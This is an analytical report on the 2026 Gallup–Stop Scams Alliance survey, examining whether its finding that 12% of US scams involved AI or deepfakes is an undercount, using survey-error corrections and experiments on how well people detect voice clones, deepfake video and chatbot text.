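# Why the 2026 Gallup–Stop Scams Alliance Survey Probably Undercounts AI and Deepfakes in US Scams

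## What the survey asked and what the 12% figure means

In June 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, a US nonprofit, published the results of a national survey on scams. Among respondents who had lost money to a scammer in 2025, or who lived with someone who had, 12% said that the scam included artificial intelligence (AI) or a deepfake. *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup's report on the survey, notes a reason to doubt this figure, which is that victims may find AI hard to detect. Someone who mistook a synthetic voice on the phone for a human one would presumably have answered no, as would someone who never wondered whether AI had written the scammer's emails. The 12% is the self-reported share of scams in which respondents noticed or suspected AI, and the share in which scammers really used it could be quite different.

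A deepfake is realistic audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI to pass as authentic. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. According to The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026), a California woman lost more than $5,000 to a scammer who used AI to imitate her daughter. RT's *AI and deepfakes driving $68 bn US scam epidemic* describes a larger scam that used video, in which a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters more than $25 million in January 2024 after a video call on which every other "colleague" was AI-generated.

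Scammers also use AI in ways that don't involve deepfakes. Consumer Federation of America's *Scamplified* (2025) describes text tools, including chatbots, that let scammers write messages quickly and without obvious spelling or grammar errors. "AI involvement" can therefore mean anything from a drafted email to a live fake video, or it can mean deepfakes only. Gallup's phrase, "AI or a deepfake", literally covers the broader meaning, but many respondents may have thought only of deepfakes when they answered.

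### Who ran the survey and who paid for it

The Alliance commissioned the survey and Gallup carried it out. Ken Westbrook, the Alliance's founder and chief executive, spent 33 years in US intelligence, including at the CIA, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ken Westbrook*. The organization wants technology companies, telecom carriers, banks and government to cooperate in stopping scams before they reach consumers. Its goals include documenting the extent of consumer fraud and raising public awareness of it, according to Stop Scams Alliance's *About Us*.

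Twelve organizations funded the survey: JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft, Somos, and M3AAWG, an industry working group against messaging abuse. Several have a commercial stake in how the public understands scams. Feedzai sells fraud detection to banks, and Meta runs platforms where scammers find victims. Gallup states that the findings are its own and do not necessarily represent the funders' views.

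The sponsors made very little of the 12% figure, which is some reassurance that these interests did not inflate it. The Stop Scams Alliance does warn on its home page that AI "is about to make things much worse". But the figure does not appear in the official press release, Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), or among the headline numbers on the project page, Gallup's *Scams in the United States*. Malek Ash (2026) also left it out of *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, a summary of the findings for Gallup's own news site. Before the fieldwork, Somos' *Gallup and Stop Scams Alliance to Explore the Scope and Impact* (2025) listed what the survey would assess: how common scams are, how much they cost, why victims do not report them and how they affect people afterwards. The list did not include AI, which suggests that measuring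 AI use was a side matter for the people who designed the questionnaire, so the item should probably be given limited weight.

### Whose scams, and which ones

The sample consisted of 5,173 US adults from the Gallup Panel, a standing pool that Gallup recruits mostly through random-digit-dial phone interviews and partly by sampling addresses. The panel is "probability-based", meaning that Gallup picks members at random and does not let people sign themselves up. Members who had given an email address answered online between 9 and 22 January 2026. The others answered by mail between 8 January and 18 February, so the survey also reached people an online poll would have missed. Gallup weighted the answers to match the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity and education.

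The questionnaire defined a scam as "when someone is deceived into losing money". Identity theft, fraudulent card charges and card skimming counted only if the scammer had personally tricked the victim. In the screening question, Gallup asked whether, at any time in 2025, a scammer had deceived the respondent or another member of the household "into losing money or providing access to a financial account". Gallup dropped those who said yes but later reported that no money was lost. The remaining 472 people represented 10% of adults after weighting. Six percent of adults were victims themselves and 4% lived with one.

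Those two percentages matter for the AI question because about four in ten of the accounts, or roughly 190 of the 472, concern somebody else in the household. A husband who describes the phone call that cost his wife $800 may not have heard the caller. If he knows only what she told him, and she never suspected a synthetic voice, he has little basis for suspecting one. He may also be more skeptical than she is and assume that a voice he never heard was AI. The report doesn't give separate AI figures for victims and household members, so we can't check whether the two groups answered differently.

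The sample also contains only scams that worked. Someone who recognizes a cloned voice and hangs up has no loss to describe, so they are never asked whether AI was involved. Victims who do report AI either realized afterwards that it had played a part, or knew at the time and trusted the scammer anyway, as could happen with an openly automated chat assistant on a fake shopping site. But people who have already fallen for a deception are unlikely to be good at detecting it.

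Finally, each respondent described only the scam that cost the household the most in 2025. If a family lost $60 to a shop with AI-made product photos and $3,000 to a fake landlord, the survey includes only the landlord scam. This could push the 12% up or down, depending on whether scams that use AI tend to cost victims more than other scams, which the survey cannot show. The figure therefore describes each household's costliest successful scam, in the opinion of one adult in the household.

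### The AI item

Respondents answered yes or no to each feature in a list under the question "Did the scam include any of the following?" The most common was a website that collected financial or personal information (40%), followed by an advance fee (24%), an investment opportunity (19%), a claim that the victim owed money (17%) and a technology or computer problem (17%). Twelve percent said yes to AI or a deepfake. These six figures add up to 129% because respondents could say yes to more than one feature. The 12% is therefore the share who said their scam included AI or a deepfake, whatever other features it had. A fake shop with AI-written text would count under both websites and AI, but only if the respondent knew that AI wrote the text.

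That proviso distinguishes the AI item from the items around it. Victims know whether they paid an advance fee or were asked for a card number on a website, but a scammer can use AI to make a message or voice that shows no trace of it. Gallup acknowledges in the report's fifteenth endnote that respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was used, and that this "may be difficult to evaluate or detect". Nobody checked the answers against recordings, messages or police files.

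Gallup also held in-depth interviews with 20 victims or members of their households, and the published excerpts suggest how little evidence a victim may have about whether a scam used AI. A woman in her twenties applied for a fake freelance job and was interviewed entirely through written messages on Microsoft Teams. A person could have written the questions, pasted them from a chatbot, or let a chatbot run the whole exchange, and nothing she describes shows which. Another woman lost money to callers who posed as a veterinary clinic that had found her missing cat. She recalled that for every question she asked, "they had the perfect answer". None of the excerpts mentions AI. Either woman could plausibly have answered yes or no to the survey's AI question, and neither answer seems likely to have been reliable.

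The methodology section gives the full text of six questions, which cover lifetime experience of scams, the 2025 scam, who the victim was and how much money was lost. Three of the six offer "Don't remember/Don't know" as an answer. For the AI question, the section shows neither the full wording nor a "don't know" option, so readers cannot tell whether the questionnaire explained what counts as AI or whether respondents could say they didn't know. If they couldn't, those without an opinion presumably ticked no or skipped the question. Either way, the remaining 88% mixes scams without AI, scams whose AI nobody noticed, and scams where the respondent had never considered whether AI was used, so it should not be read as the share of scams that were free of AI.

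### How precise the 12% is

Even if respondents could always recognize AI and answer the question perfectly, the figure would still carry sampling error, because a different random sample of adults would have produced a somewhat different number. For results based on the 472 respondents, Gallup gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points at the 95% confidence level, which already accounts for the extra variance from weighting.

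The margin of error for the 12% figure is about 3.4 points, smaller than the quoted 5.2, so the interval runs from roughly 9% to 15%. Pollsters quote the margin for a share near 50%, where it is widest. The margin is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share. That root is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.325 when p is 12%, so the margin for 12% is 5.2 × 0.325 / 0.5, or about 3.4 points.

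(The margin for the full sample appears in two versions. Gallup's report has 1.6 points. Thomson-DeVeaux (2026), in *Americans are inundated with suspected scams*, an Associated Press story based on early access to the survey, has 1.4, which is what the formula yields for 5,173 people if one ignores the weighting. Nothing about the AI figure depends on the difference.)

Twelve percent of 472 is about 57 people, though the exact count could be slightly different because the percentage is weighted. They make up around 1% of everyone who took part in the survey. That is enough people to say that the self-reported share is probably not 5% or 20%, but too few to answer most follow-up questions, such as how many of them heard a suspicious voice and how many saw a suspicious video. Any percentage within a group that size would have a margin of error of up to 15 points in each direction, and Gallup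 withheld results for some groups because the samples were too small.

Surveying ten times as many victims would narrow the interval to about one point on either side, but the survey would still measure the share of scams that people *say* involved AI.

### Why 12% of $68 billion is not a figure for AI losses

The survey's most widely repeated figure was its estimated total loss of $68 billion in 2025. Gallup obtained it by multiplying the weighted share of adults who said they were personally victims (5.8%) by the adult population (267,241,508) and the mean loss these victims reported ($4,371).

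The mean loss is the least reliable part of the estimate because scam losses are very uneven. Across all the accounts, including those about other household members, the median loss was $500, but the mean was $5,578 because of a few losses in the tens of thousands. A few more or fewer such losses in the sample would have changed the total substantially. Gallup's 95% interval is $2,055 to $7,725 for the mean personal loss and $33 billion to $114 billion for the total. Gallup calls the estimate a minimum because it covers one scam per household and leaves out minors and anything respondents forgot or chose not to mention.

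Other totals differ by far more than that interval. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026) put reported losses at a record $15.9 billion and mentioned estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The Consumer Federation of America built on complaints to the FBI to estimate that online scams and crimes caused $148.2 billion in losses in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). These estimates do not all cover the same crimes, and $68 billion is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of what adults say they personally lost.

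The 12% figure is a share of scams, not dollars, so taking 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion, is not a sound estimate of what AI scams cost Americans. If 12% of the 15.5 million victims implied by Gallup's formula lost money to a scam with AI, that would be about 1.9 million people. Their losses would total a little under $1 billion if each lost the median $500, or about $16 billion if their average loss was twice the overall average. Both totals are compatible with everything Gallup published, because the report does not break losses down by answers to the AI question. A breakdown would not have helped much, because an average over 57 people would depend heavily on the two or three who lost the most.

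The two numbers also describe different sets of scams. The 12% includes scams that happened to other members of the household, while the $68 billion excludes them so that Gallup could project from individuals to the adult population. Even a correct total for scams that included AI would not measure what AI cost the victims, because some of those scams would have succeeded without it.

### What happened to the figure in the press

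Gallup took some care to present the 12% figure as something respondents reported. The line in large type reads "12% of scams are reported to include AI or a deepfake", and the sentence beside it also attributes the finding to respondents. 极目新闻's *2025年约一成美国人遭诈骗共损失680亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news item that drew on the Xinhua agency, stated that 12% of the successful scams in the United States in 2025 involved AI or deepfake technology, without indicating that the figure rests on respondents' judgment.

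RT attributed the figure to respondents in the body of its story, but its headline said AI and deepfakes were "driving" a $68 billion epidemic. No question in the survey could support that claim. Only 12% of respondents mentioned AI or deepfakes, which ranked behind at least five other features, so they were not obviously driving the epidemic, and the survey did not ask whether the scam would have failed without AI. The Associated Press, which had the results first, avoided the problem by not mentioning AI. Feedzai's *What's Unifying Americans in Polarizing Times* (2026) misstated a different result, reporting that 98% of adults see a "national security threat" when 98% had said that scams pose a threat to individuals in the US.

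RT made one more change, which may well be right. Its story said the survey's authors noted that the 12% "may understate the real scale", but they wrote only that AI may be hard for victims to detect and hard to evaluate. The claim that the figure is too low is an inference from this, and a natural one, since AI that nobody detects goes uncounted. But the same difficulty can also lead respondents to report AI that wasn't there. Someone who has read about deepfakes may mistake an ordinary stolen photograph for one, or attribute a fluent email to a chatbot when a person wrote it. The 12% is too low only if respondents missed AI in more cases than they imagined it, which depends on how often people make each mistake and how common AI is in scams.

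## How unrecognized and wrongly suspected AI use shift a self-reported share

The self-reported share falls when respondents miss AI use and rises when they wrongly suspect it, so the 12% would be exactly right if the survey contained equal numbers of each error.

Medical tests also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Epidemiologists have had a way to correct for these errors since the 1970s, and the same arithmetic works for a yes-or-no question about scams.

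### The correction formula

Sensitivity is the share of scams using AI that respondents correctly identify as using it, and specificity is the share of other scams that they correctly identify as not using it. The false-alarm rate is the share of scams without AI that respondents wrongly say used it, which equals one minus the specificity. If respondents recognize AI in 50 of every 100 scams that used it and suspect it in 5 of every 100 that didn't, sensitivity is 50%, specificity is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

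Let p be the true share of scams that used AI, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Some of the yes answers come from scams with AI, which make up p of the total and which respondents recognize at the rate Se. The rest come from scams without AI, which make up 1 − p of the total and which respondents wrongly suspect at the rate 1 − Sp. Adding the two gives

observed share = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

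Gallup's survey supplies the observed share, and the unknown is p. Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains p gives observed + Sp − 1 = p(Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

p = (observed + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) introduced it and showed that the share of tests that come back positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

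*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the formula to a rapid HIV test. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the 94% sensitivity and 97% specificity found in a separate validation study lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. Wrongly flagging only 3 in 100 people without HIV had more than doubled the apparent prevalence. The specificity was uncertain because it came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

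Gallup's AI item has no validation study. Edwards and colleagues suggest that researchers in this position try a range of plausible values for sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and discard those that could not have produced the observed share. If respondents say yes more often about scams with AI than about scams without it, an observed share of 12% means that the false-alarm rate is at most 12% and sensitivity is at least 12%. If they said yes equally often in both cases, the denominator would be zero, and we could not infer from the 12% how many scams used AI.

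### What the 12% becomes under different assumptions

The sensitivity and specificity values in this table are illustrative, not measured. The range in the fourth column comes from applying the same correction to both ends of the survey's sampling interval, roughly 9% to 15%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied true share | Range from sampling error | Yes answers that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
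| 50% | 100% | 24% | 17% to 31% | none |
| 50% | 95% | 16% | 8% to 23% | 35% |
| 30% | 95% | 28% | 14% to 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 0% to 13% | 79% |

The top row shows the case people usually have in mind when they call the figure too low. Respondents miss half of the AI use and never suspect it wrongly, so the true share is double the reported one. If they also wrongly report AI in one of every 20 scams that didn't use it, most of that difference disappears. At one in 10, the true share falls below the reported one. The correction also divides the margin of sampling error by Se + Sp − 1, which widens it from 3.4 points to about 7.5 in the second row and 13.5 in the third.

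False alarms have a large effect when few scams use AI, because there are many more chances to suspect AI wrongly than to recognize it correctly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scams used AI and respondents recognize it in half of them, giving 25 yes answers. If they also wrongly suspect AI in 10% of the other 950 scams, that adds 95 yes answers, for a total of 120, or Gallup's 12%. Respondents would be right about 880 of the 1,000 scams, yet nearly four in five of their yes answers would be mistaken. If half of all scams used AI, the same false-alarm rate would produce only 50 mistaken yes answers, because only 500 scams would not involve AI.

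There is a simple condition for an undercount. Setting p greater than the observed share and rearranging gives

false-alarm rate < observed × (1 − Se) / (1 − observed)

At a sensitivity of 50%, the right-hand side is 0.12 × 0.5 / 0.88, or 6.8%, so the survey undercounts AI if the false-alarm rate is below about 7% and overcounts it if the rate is higher. Bristol Vaccine Centre describes the same threshold for medical tests, as the specificity above which missed cases outweigh false positives. The threshold falls as sensitivity rises, from 9.5% if respondents recognize only 30% of the AI to 2.7% if they recognize 80%. The case for an undercount therefore needs evidence both that people are bad at noticing AI and that they rarely suspect it wrongly.

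### Whether a false-alarm rate of 7% is realistic

Surveys have produced error rates around seven false alarms per 100 on questions much easier than Gallup's. *It's JAMA time, baby! Junk science presented as public health research* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, repeats two examples from a 1997 article by David Hemenway. The National Rifle Association reported 3 million dues-paying members, about 1.5% of American adults, but 4% to 10% of respondents in national telephone surveys claimed to be dues-paying members. Fewer than 3% of households bought *Sports Illustrated*, but 15% of respondents said they subscribed. Even if every real member and subscriber answered yes, the false-alarm rates would be roughly 2.5% to 8.6% for the NRA and at least 12% for the magazine.

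Hemenway argued that an estimate of 2.5 million self-defense gun uses a year in the US could be ten times too high. With about 200 million adults, roughly one false yes per 90 respondents would produce an error that large. *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, from the Harvard Injury Control Research Center, explains that false positives can lead to large overestimates of anything rare.

I would not apply these rates directly to the AI item. Some people who said they subscribed to a magazine may have just read it regularly, and there is no close parallel for deepfakes. AI use in scams may also not be rare, which would make false alarms matter less. But scam victims mostly have to guess whether AI was used, whereas NRA members presumably know whether they pay dues.

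Fraud surveys have also had trouble with false alarms. Langton, Krebs and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Quality of the National Crime Victimization Survey Supplemental Fraud Survey*, describe how the Justice Department's statistics bureau developed a fraud survey for 2017. Researchers tested the questions in about 300 online interviews and 40 in person. In the early rounds, many respondents said yes because of experiences that weren't fraud, such as legitimate investments that lost money and fast food that didn't look like its picture. They rewrote the questions until such answers became less common. The bureau had expected about 12% of respondents to be victims (the match with Gallup's 12% is a coincidence), but the finished survey found 1.2%.

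A Federal Trade Commission survey put the share of fraud victims for the same year at 15.9%, according to Security Magazine's *40 Million U.S. Adults Were Victims of Fraud in 2017* (2019). False alarms probably don't fully explain a gap this large. Langton and colleagues point out that the bureau's questions may have been narrow enough to screen out real victims, and the two surveys defined fraud differently. Still, if careful wording can remove that many mistaken answers about whether someone lost money to fraud, the wording of a question about AI probably matters at least as much. The bureau asked about specific experiences and avoided asking people to label themselves as victims, whereas Gallup asks for a label in its AI item. Asking "Did the caller sound like someone you know?" would have relied on what the victim heard, although the answer alone could not have established that the voice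 was synthetic.

### How the definition of AI use changes the answer

Sensitivity depends on the type of AI use. A victim may well learn that a video of a celebrity endorsing an investment was fake, because the celebrity denied it or the investment turned out not to exist. The same victim usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the follow-up emails. Text messages, emails or direct messages were the main channel in just over half of the scams described to Gallup, so many of those scams could have involved AI-written text, which victims are least able to detect.

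Suppose, again as an illustration, that 10% of scams used a deepfake, another 40% used AI only to write text, and 50% used no AI. Respondents recognize half of the deepfakes (5% of all scams) and a tenth of the AI text (4%), and they wrongly suspect AI in 6% of the scams that had none (3%). They would therefore report AI in 12% of all scams, which is far below the 50% that used AI in any way but slightly above the 10% that used a deepfake.

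The answers in this example stay the same, but under the narrow definition, people who correctly spotted AI text count as false alarms because they said yes about a scam without a deepfake. The survey could therefore easily undercount AI without undercounting deepfakes. The claim that it undercounts AI is also much easier to defend, since AI text can be both common and very hard to recognize.

Respondents can also answer yes correctly for the wrong reason. If a human caller read from a script that a chatbot wrote, a respondent who answers yes because the voice seemed synthetic is still correct under the broad definition. Sensitivity in the formula includes these lucky guesses, so it can be higher than people's real ability to detect AI.

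### Other errors and their directions

Some further errors affect how well respondents recognize AI, while others affect which scams get into the survey at all.

Second-hand accounts, about four in ten of the total, probably lower the reported share, because these respondents have less information about the scam. If victims recognized half of the AI and other household members only 30%, overall sensitivity would be about 42% (assuming AI was equally common in both groups' scams). At a specificity of 95%, the implied true share would then be 19% instead of 16%. This assumes that household members raise no more false alarms than victims do, which may be wrong. Edwards and colleagues note that groups with different error rates need separate corrections, which isn't possible here without separate AI figures for the two groups.

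**Counting only the costliest scam** could raise or lower the figure, but probably not by much, because it makes no difference for households that lost money to only one scam in 2025. In the Justice Department's survey, 5% of victims had experienced more than one type of fraud (Lohr, *Fighting Fraud with Statistics*), and only about 2% of the victims of each type had experienced that type more than once (Langton and colleagues).

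The survey misses scams that victims never discovered, which more likely lowers the reported share of scams involving AI than raises it. *Financial frauds' victim profiles in developing countries* gives the example of fake charities, whose donors may learn of the fraud only when the authorities contact them. In the Justice Department's survey, 69% of people classified as victims of charity fraud thought they had been defrauded, compared with 81% for prize and grant fraud. If AI makes a deception more convincing, undiscovered scams should involve AI more often than the ones people report to Gallup. But a fake charity that uses only printed letters can also go unnoticed for years, so I hold this view only weakly.

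Survey respondents also often fail to report scams that investigators know about. For *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed households from which postal inspectors had intercepted payments to mail scammers. Over a third of the 823 respondents, all aged 60 or older, reported no fraud in the past year. Some of them may have been right. The researchers had addresses but no names, so another member of the household may have filled in the questionnaire, and inspectors had identified many of the addresses more than 12 months before the survey. Earlier research found denial rates of up to 70% for some types of fraud, according to *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization* (Beals, 2014). These rates concern whether a scam happened, not whether it used AI. They affect the 12% only if people who don't report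 scams encountered AI more or less often than those who do, and neither study can show whether they did.

Memory errors can raise or lower the reported AI share. A victim answering in February 2026 about a call from January 2025 may have forgotten the slight delay before each reply, making them less likely to identify the caller as AI. They may also have forgotten the scam entirely, but this changes the share only if people forget AI scams at a different rate from other scams. Some respondents will misdate a 2024 scam to 2025, which lowers the share a little if AI was less common in 2024. Memories can also change to fit what people have learned since, so that they remember an ordinary-sounding voice as "robotic", which would add both correct and mistaken reports of AI.

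**News coverage that prompts suspicion** pushes the figure up, which can make it more or less accurate. In U.S. News' *Survey nearly half of Americans receive scam messages every day* (2026), a poll that overlapped with Gallup's mail fieldwork, a majority of respondents believed that AI was making scams harder to identify. People who believe this are presumably more likely to suspect AI in their own case, whether or not it was used. If news stories raise both sensitivity and the false-alarm rate by five points, the self-reported share rises by five points, whatever the true share is. With a true share of 16%, each 1,000 scams would yield 50 additional yes answers, about 8 of them correct and 42 false alarms.

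The questionnaire can also influence answers. Beals randomly assigned 3,000 adults to three versions of a fraud survey with identical fraud questions. In the version that was presented as a crime survey and began with six questions about crimes such as robbery, 24% reported fraud in the past year, compared with 28% in the neutral version. A four-point shift is modest for a figure in the twenties but would be a third of Gallup's 12%. It is hard to guess whether the context of Gallup's AI question raised or lowered reports of AI use. Naming "AI or a deepfake" may have suggested the idea to some respondents, and victims may find it less embarrassing to have lost money to sophisticated technology than to an ordinary liar.

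**Scams that only advertise an "AI" product** raise the reported share. A scammer can sell shares in an imaginary AI trading program without using any AI, but a victim could reasonably say that the scam "included" it. In the survey, 19% of scams involved investment opportunities. If one in ten of those were about an AI product, and the victims answered yes for that reason alone, they would account for 1.9 of the 12 percentage points. No published figure shows how often this happened, and some of these scams will also have used a deepfake in their advertising, which would make the yes correct. Unlike most of the other errors, this one would have been easy to prevent by asking respondents who said yes what they thought the AI had done.

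## Experiments on whether people can tell synthetic voices, video and text from real ones

The calculations so far assumed values for sensitivity and specificity. Researchers have measured both in controlled experiments, usually by asking participants to label each clip in a mix of real and AI-made ones. But the participants had not lost money to anyone in the clips, and most knew that some clips were fake.

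### Voices

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 US speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offers instant voice cloning from $5 a month. They then asked 300 listeners whether single clips, mostly a few seconds long, were real or AI-generated. The listeners recognized 60.8% of the clones and mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI. They had heard two examples of each kind beforehand, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, so the listeners were better prepared than someone answering an unexpected call.

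Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested UK listeners, 50 in each of three experiments, on AI voices that also came from ElevenLabs. When the AI voices were clones of particular speakers, listeners identified 42% of them as AI and called 38% of the human voices AI, hardly better than guessing. When the AI voices were generic, imitating nobody in particular, listeners identified 59% of them and called only 19% of the human voices AI. Both experiments used the same 40 human recordings, and listeners were twice as likely to call these AI when the AI voices around them were more convincing. People therefore don't have a fixed rate of mistaking human voices for AI that could be applied to scam victims. The third experiment mixed all three kinds of voice. Listeners identified 61% of the generic voices and 30% of the clones, and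 called 28% of the human voices AI. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from every recording, which probably made the task harder.

A scammer posing as a bank employee doesn't need to sound like anyone in particular, so they could use either a generic synthetic voice or a clone of a stranger's voice. The results for both kinds of voice may therefore be relevant to such calls.

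In the largest of these studies, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people playing an online game made 35,532 judgments of real speech and of speech from 138 AI systems. They recognized 71.2% of the fakes and called 35.9% of the real recordings fake. They recognized only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, which scammers can easily get, almost the same share as in Barrington and colleagues' study. In a 2021 version of the game, players recognized 72.9% of the fakes and called 27.3% of the real recordings fake. Müller and Choong interpret the increase in real recordings called fake as growing distrust of real speech. They may be right, but the newer version also used different fakes and at least some different real recordings, and Lavan and colleagues' results suggest that convincing fakes are enough to make people doubt real voices.

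Only one of the voice experiments used both scam scripts and a comparison with human callers. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had two American men and two AI voices read the openings of four scam calls (about a bank, taxes, a lottery and a prize) and played the 16 clips to 22 US listeners. The listeners labeled 37.5% correctly, but "unsure" counted as a wrong answer, so this doesn't necessarily mean they did worse than guessing. A separate measure of how well they told the two kinds of voice apart was near zero. The results for individual clips imply that listeners called the human voices AI at least 40% of the time, though this could partly reflect how those two men read.

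Many listeners cited "um", pauses and emotion as signs of a human, but the researchers had written such hesitations into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Others assumed that banks use automated systems and answered "AI" whatever the voice sounded like. A scam victim could make the same assumption about a caller who claimed to be from a bank, and so mistake a human caller for AI.

Live conversation seems to be harder to fake than a short clip. *Human or Machine?* (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of dialogues involving 28 people and nine AI systems that listen and speak, and none of the systems passed as human. Such a system has to get the timing and flow of a conversation right as well as the sound of the voice. Barrington and colleagues also found that people did better with longer and unscripted clips. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips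 and 77% for unscripted ones. This is some evidence against assuming that victims miss nearly all AI voices, since a scam call can last many minutes. But a scammer who talks through voice-changing software can converse normally, and one who plays a ten-second recording of a crying relative needs hardly any conversation.

### Faces and video

People seem to do somewhat better with video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants each judged four videos. They recognized 72% of the deepfakes and called about 21% of the real videos fake. Nearly nine in ten were aged 21 to 30, and the study recruited through social media and acquaintances, so the participants may not resemble the average scam victim. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants accepted about 27% of fake clips as real, which is a similar detection rate.

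Fake still images are harder to detect. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine earlier studies of AI-made faces and concludes that untrained people often performed near chance on high-quality fakes. A romance scammer may need only a few of these pictures for a profile, and the victim has no reason to examine them for flaws.

These results are an imperfect guide to video calls like the one used in the Arup fraud. On a live call, the victim can ask questions and watch the other person move, which should help. But the victim is also busy with the conversation and may blame any oddity on a bad connection. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes 72 recorded sessions with live face swaps, but they were meant to test automated identity checks, so the results don't show how often a person would have noticed the swap.

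### Text and conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged text messages with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time.

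Participants in this format had to call one of the two a machine, so anyone who took the model for the person also took the person for the model. They recognized GPT-4.5 in only 27% of games and wrongly identified the human as AI in the other 73%. This forced choice inflates the false-alarm rate. In an earlier experiment that Jones and Bergen cite, participants talked to one partner at a time and judged the older model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, so they recognized it in just under half of the conversations.

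GPT-4.5 did much worse without instructions to play a character, passing for the human only 36% of the time. GPT-4o, also without a character, passed 21% of the time, about the same as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A victim might therefore notice replies that a careless scammer pastes from a chatbot, but only if they think to look. The participants did best when they said something strange or tried to override the model's instructions, and a victim who believes they are texting a new romantic partner has little reason to do either. In 61% of the games the participants made small talk, as people do when they are getting to know someone.

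These models date from 2024 and 2025, so scammers could have used similar ones in the year Gallup asked about, and later progress doesn't affect the comparison. Emails and text messages that AI drafts and a scammer edits are probably even harder to recognize, because recipients see only the edited version.

### What an accuracy near 50% means

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with 62% for audio. In newer voice studies, accuracy was about 64% (Barrington and colleagues), 69% (Müller and Choong) and 52% for the clones in Lavan and colleagues' second experiment. These figures don't mean that people notice about half of the AI they encounter.

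When a test contains equal numbers of real and fake clips, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A participant who calls every clip real therefore scores 50% without recognizing a single fake. Someone who says "fake" to a random tenth of the clips also scores 50%, and so does someone who tosses a coin each time. None of them can tell real from fake at all, yet their sensitivities are 0%, 10% and 50%. (For all three, sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, which is the case in which the correction formula has a zero denominator.)

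Participants in a laboratory know that some samples are fake and tend to assume that many are, so it is reasonable for them to answer "fake" about half the time. People who answer the phone don't expect fakes. If they are no better than laboratory listeners at hearing the differences between real and synthetic voices, they will probably notice far fewer synthetic ones, because a voice has to sound much more artificial before they think of AI.

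### What people notice without a warning

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed 354 people in the UK four genuine clips of Tom Cruise and one high-quality deepfake of him, and showed another 361 people five genuine clips. Neither group received a warning. Afterwards, 32.9% of the people who had seen the deepfake said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of the other group. The deepfake had no detectable effect on suspicion, although with groups of this size the study could have missed a real increase of about five percentage points. People who reported something odd most often pointed to one of the genuine clips.

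A third group of 365 people learned in advance that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected just the deepfake, and 45% selected more than one video. The scoring was strict, since Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time. Still, the other 78% all selected at least one genuine video.

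Other experiments have found that warnings mainly make people more suspicious. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) cites evidence that a warning can lead people to reject authentic clips without helping them catch deepfakes. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), people warned before watching fake videos were no more accurate than other viewers but seemed more confident. News coverage of AI scams may affect survey answers in the same way.

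In a second experiment, Barrington and colleagues asked 304 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, whether two clips came from the same speaker. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener said "same person" for 83% of the pairs, compared with 100% when both clips were real and 11% when they came from two different people with similar voices. Most clones can therefore pass as a particular person when the listener isn't thinking about AI. The 11% shows that people also sometimes mistake one human voice for another. A father who learns that his daughter never made the frightened call he received may conclude that a scammer cloned her voice, when the caller was a stranger with a similar voice crying on a bad line.

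### Judgments made after the fact

The people who answered Gallup's question had no warning during the scam, but by the time of the survey they knew they had been deceived, and the question suggested AI. Their situation differs from both of those that Lewis and colleagues compared, but three experiments come fairly close to it.

In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), participants watched two videos without knowing that the study was about deepfakes. The researchers then explained what deepfakes are and asked them to judge what they had seen. Accuracy was 51%, compared with 66% in another study whose viewers knew from the start what to look for. Both studies used clips from the same Facebook collection, so the difference is probably not just due to the material, but they were separate experiments with different participants.

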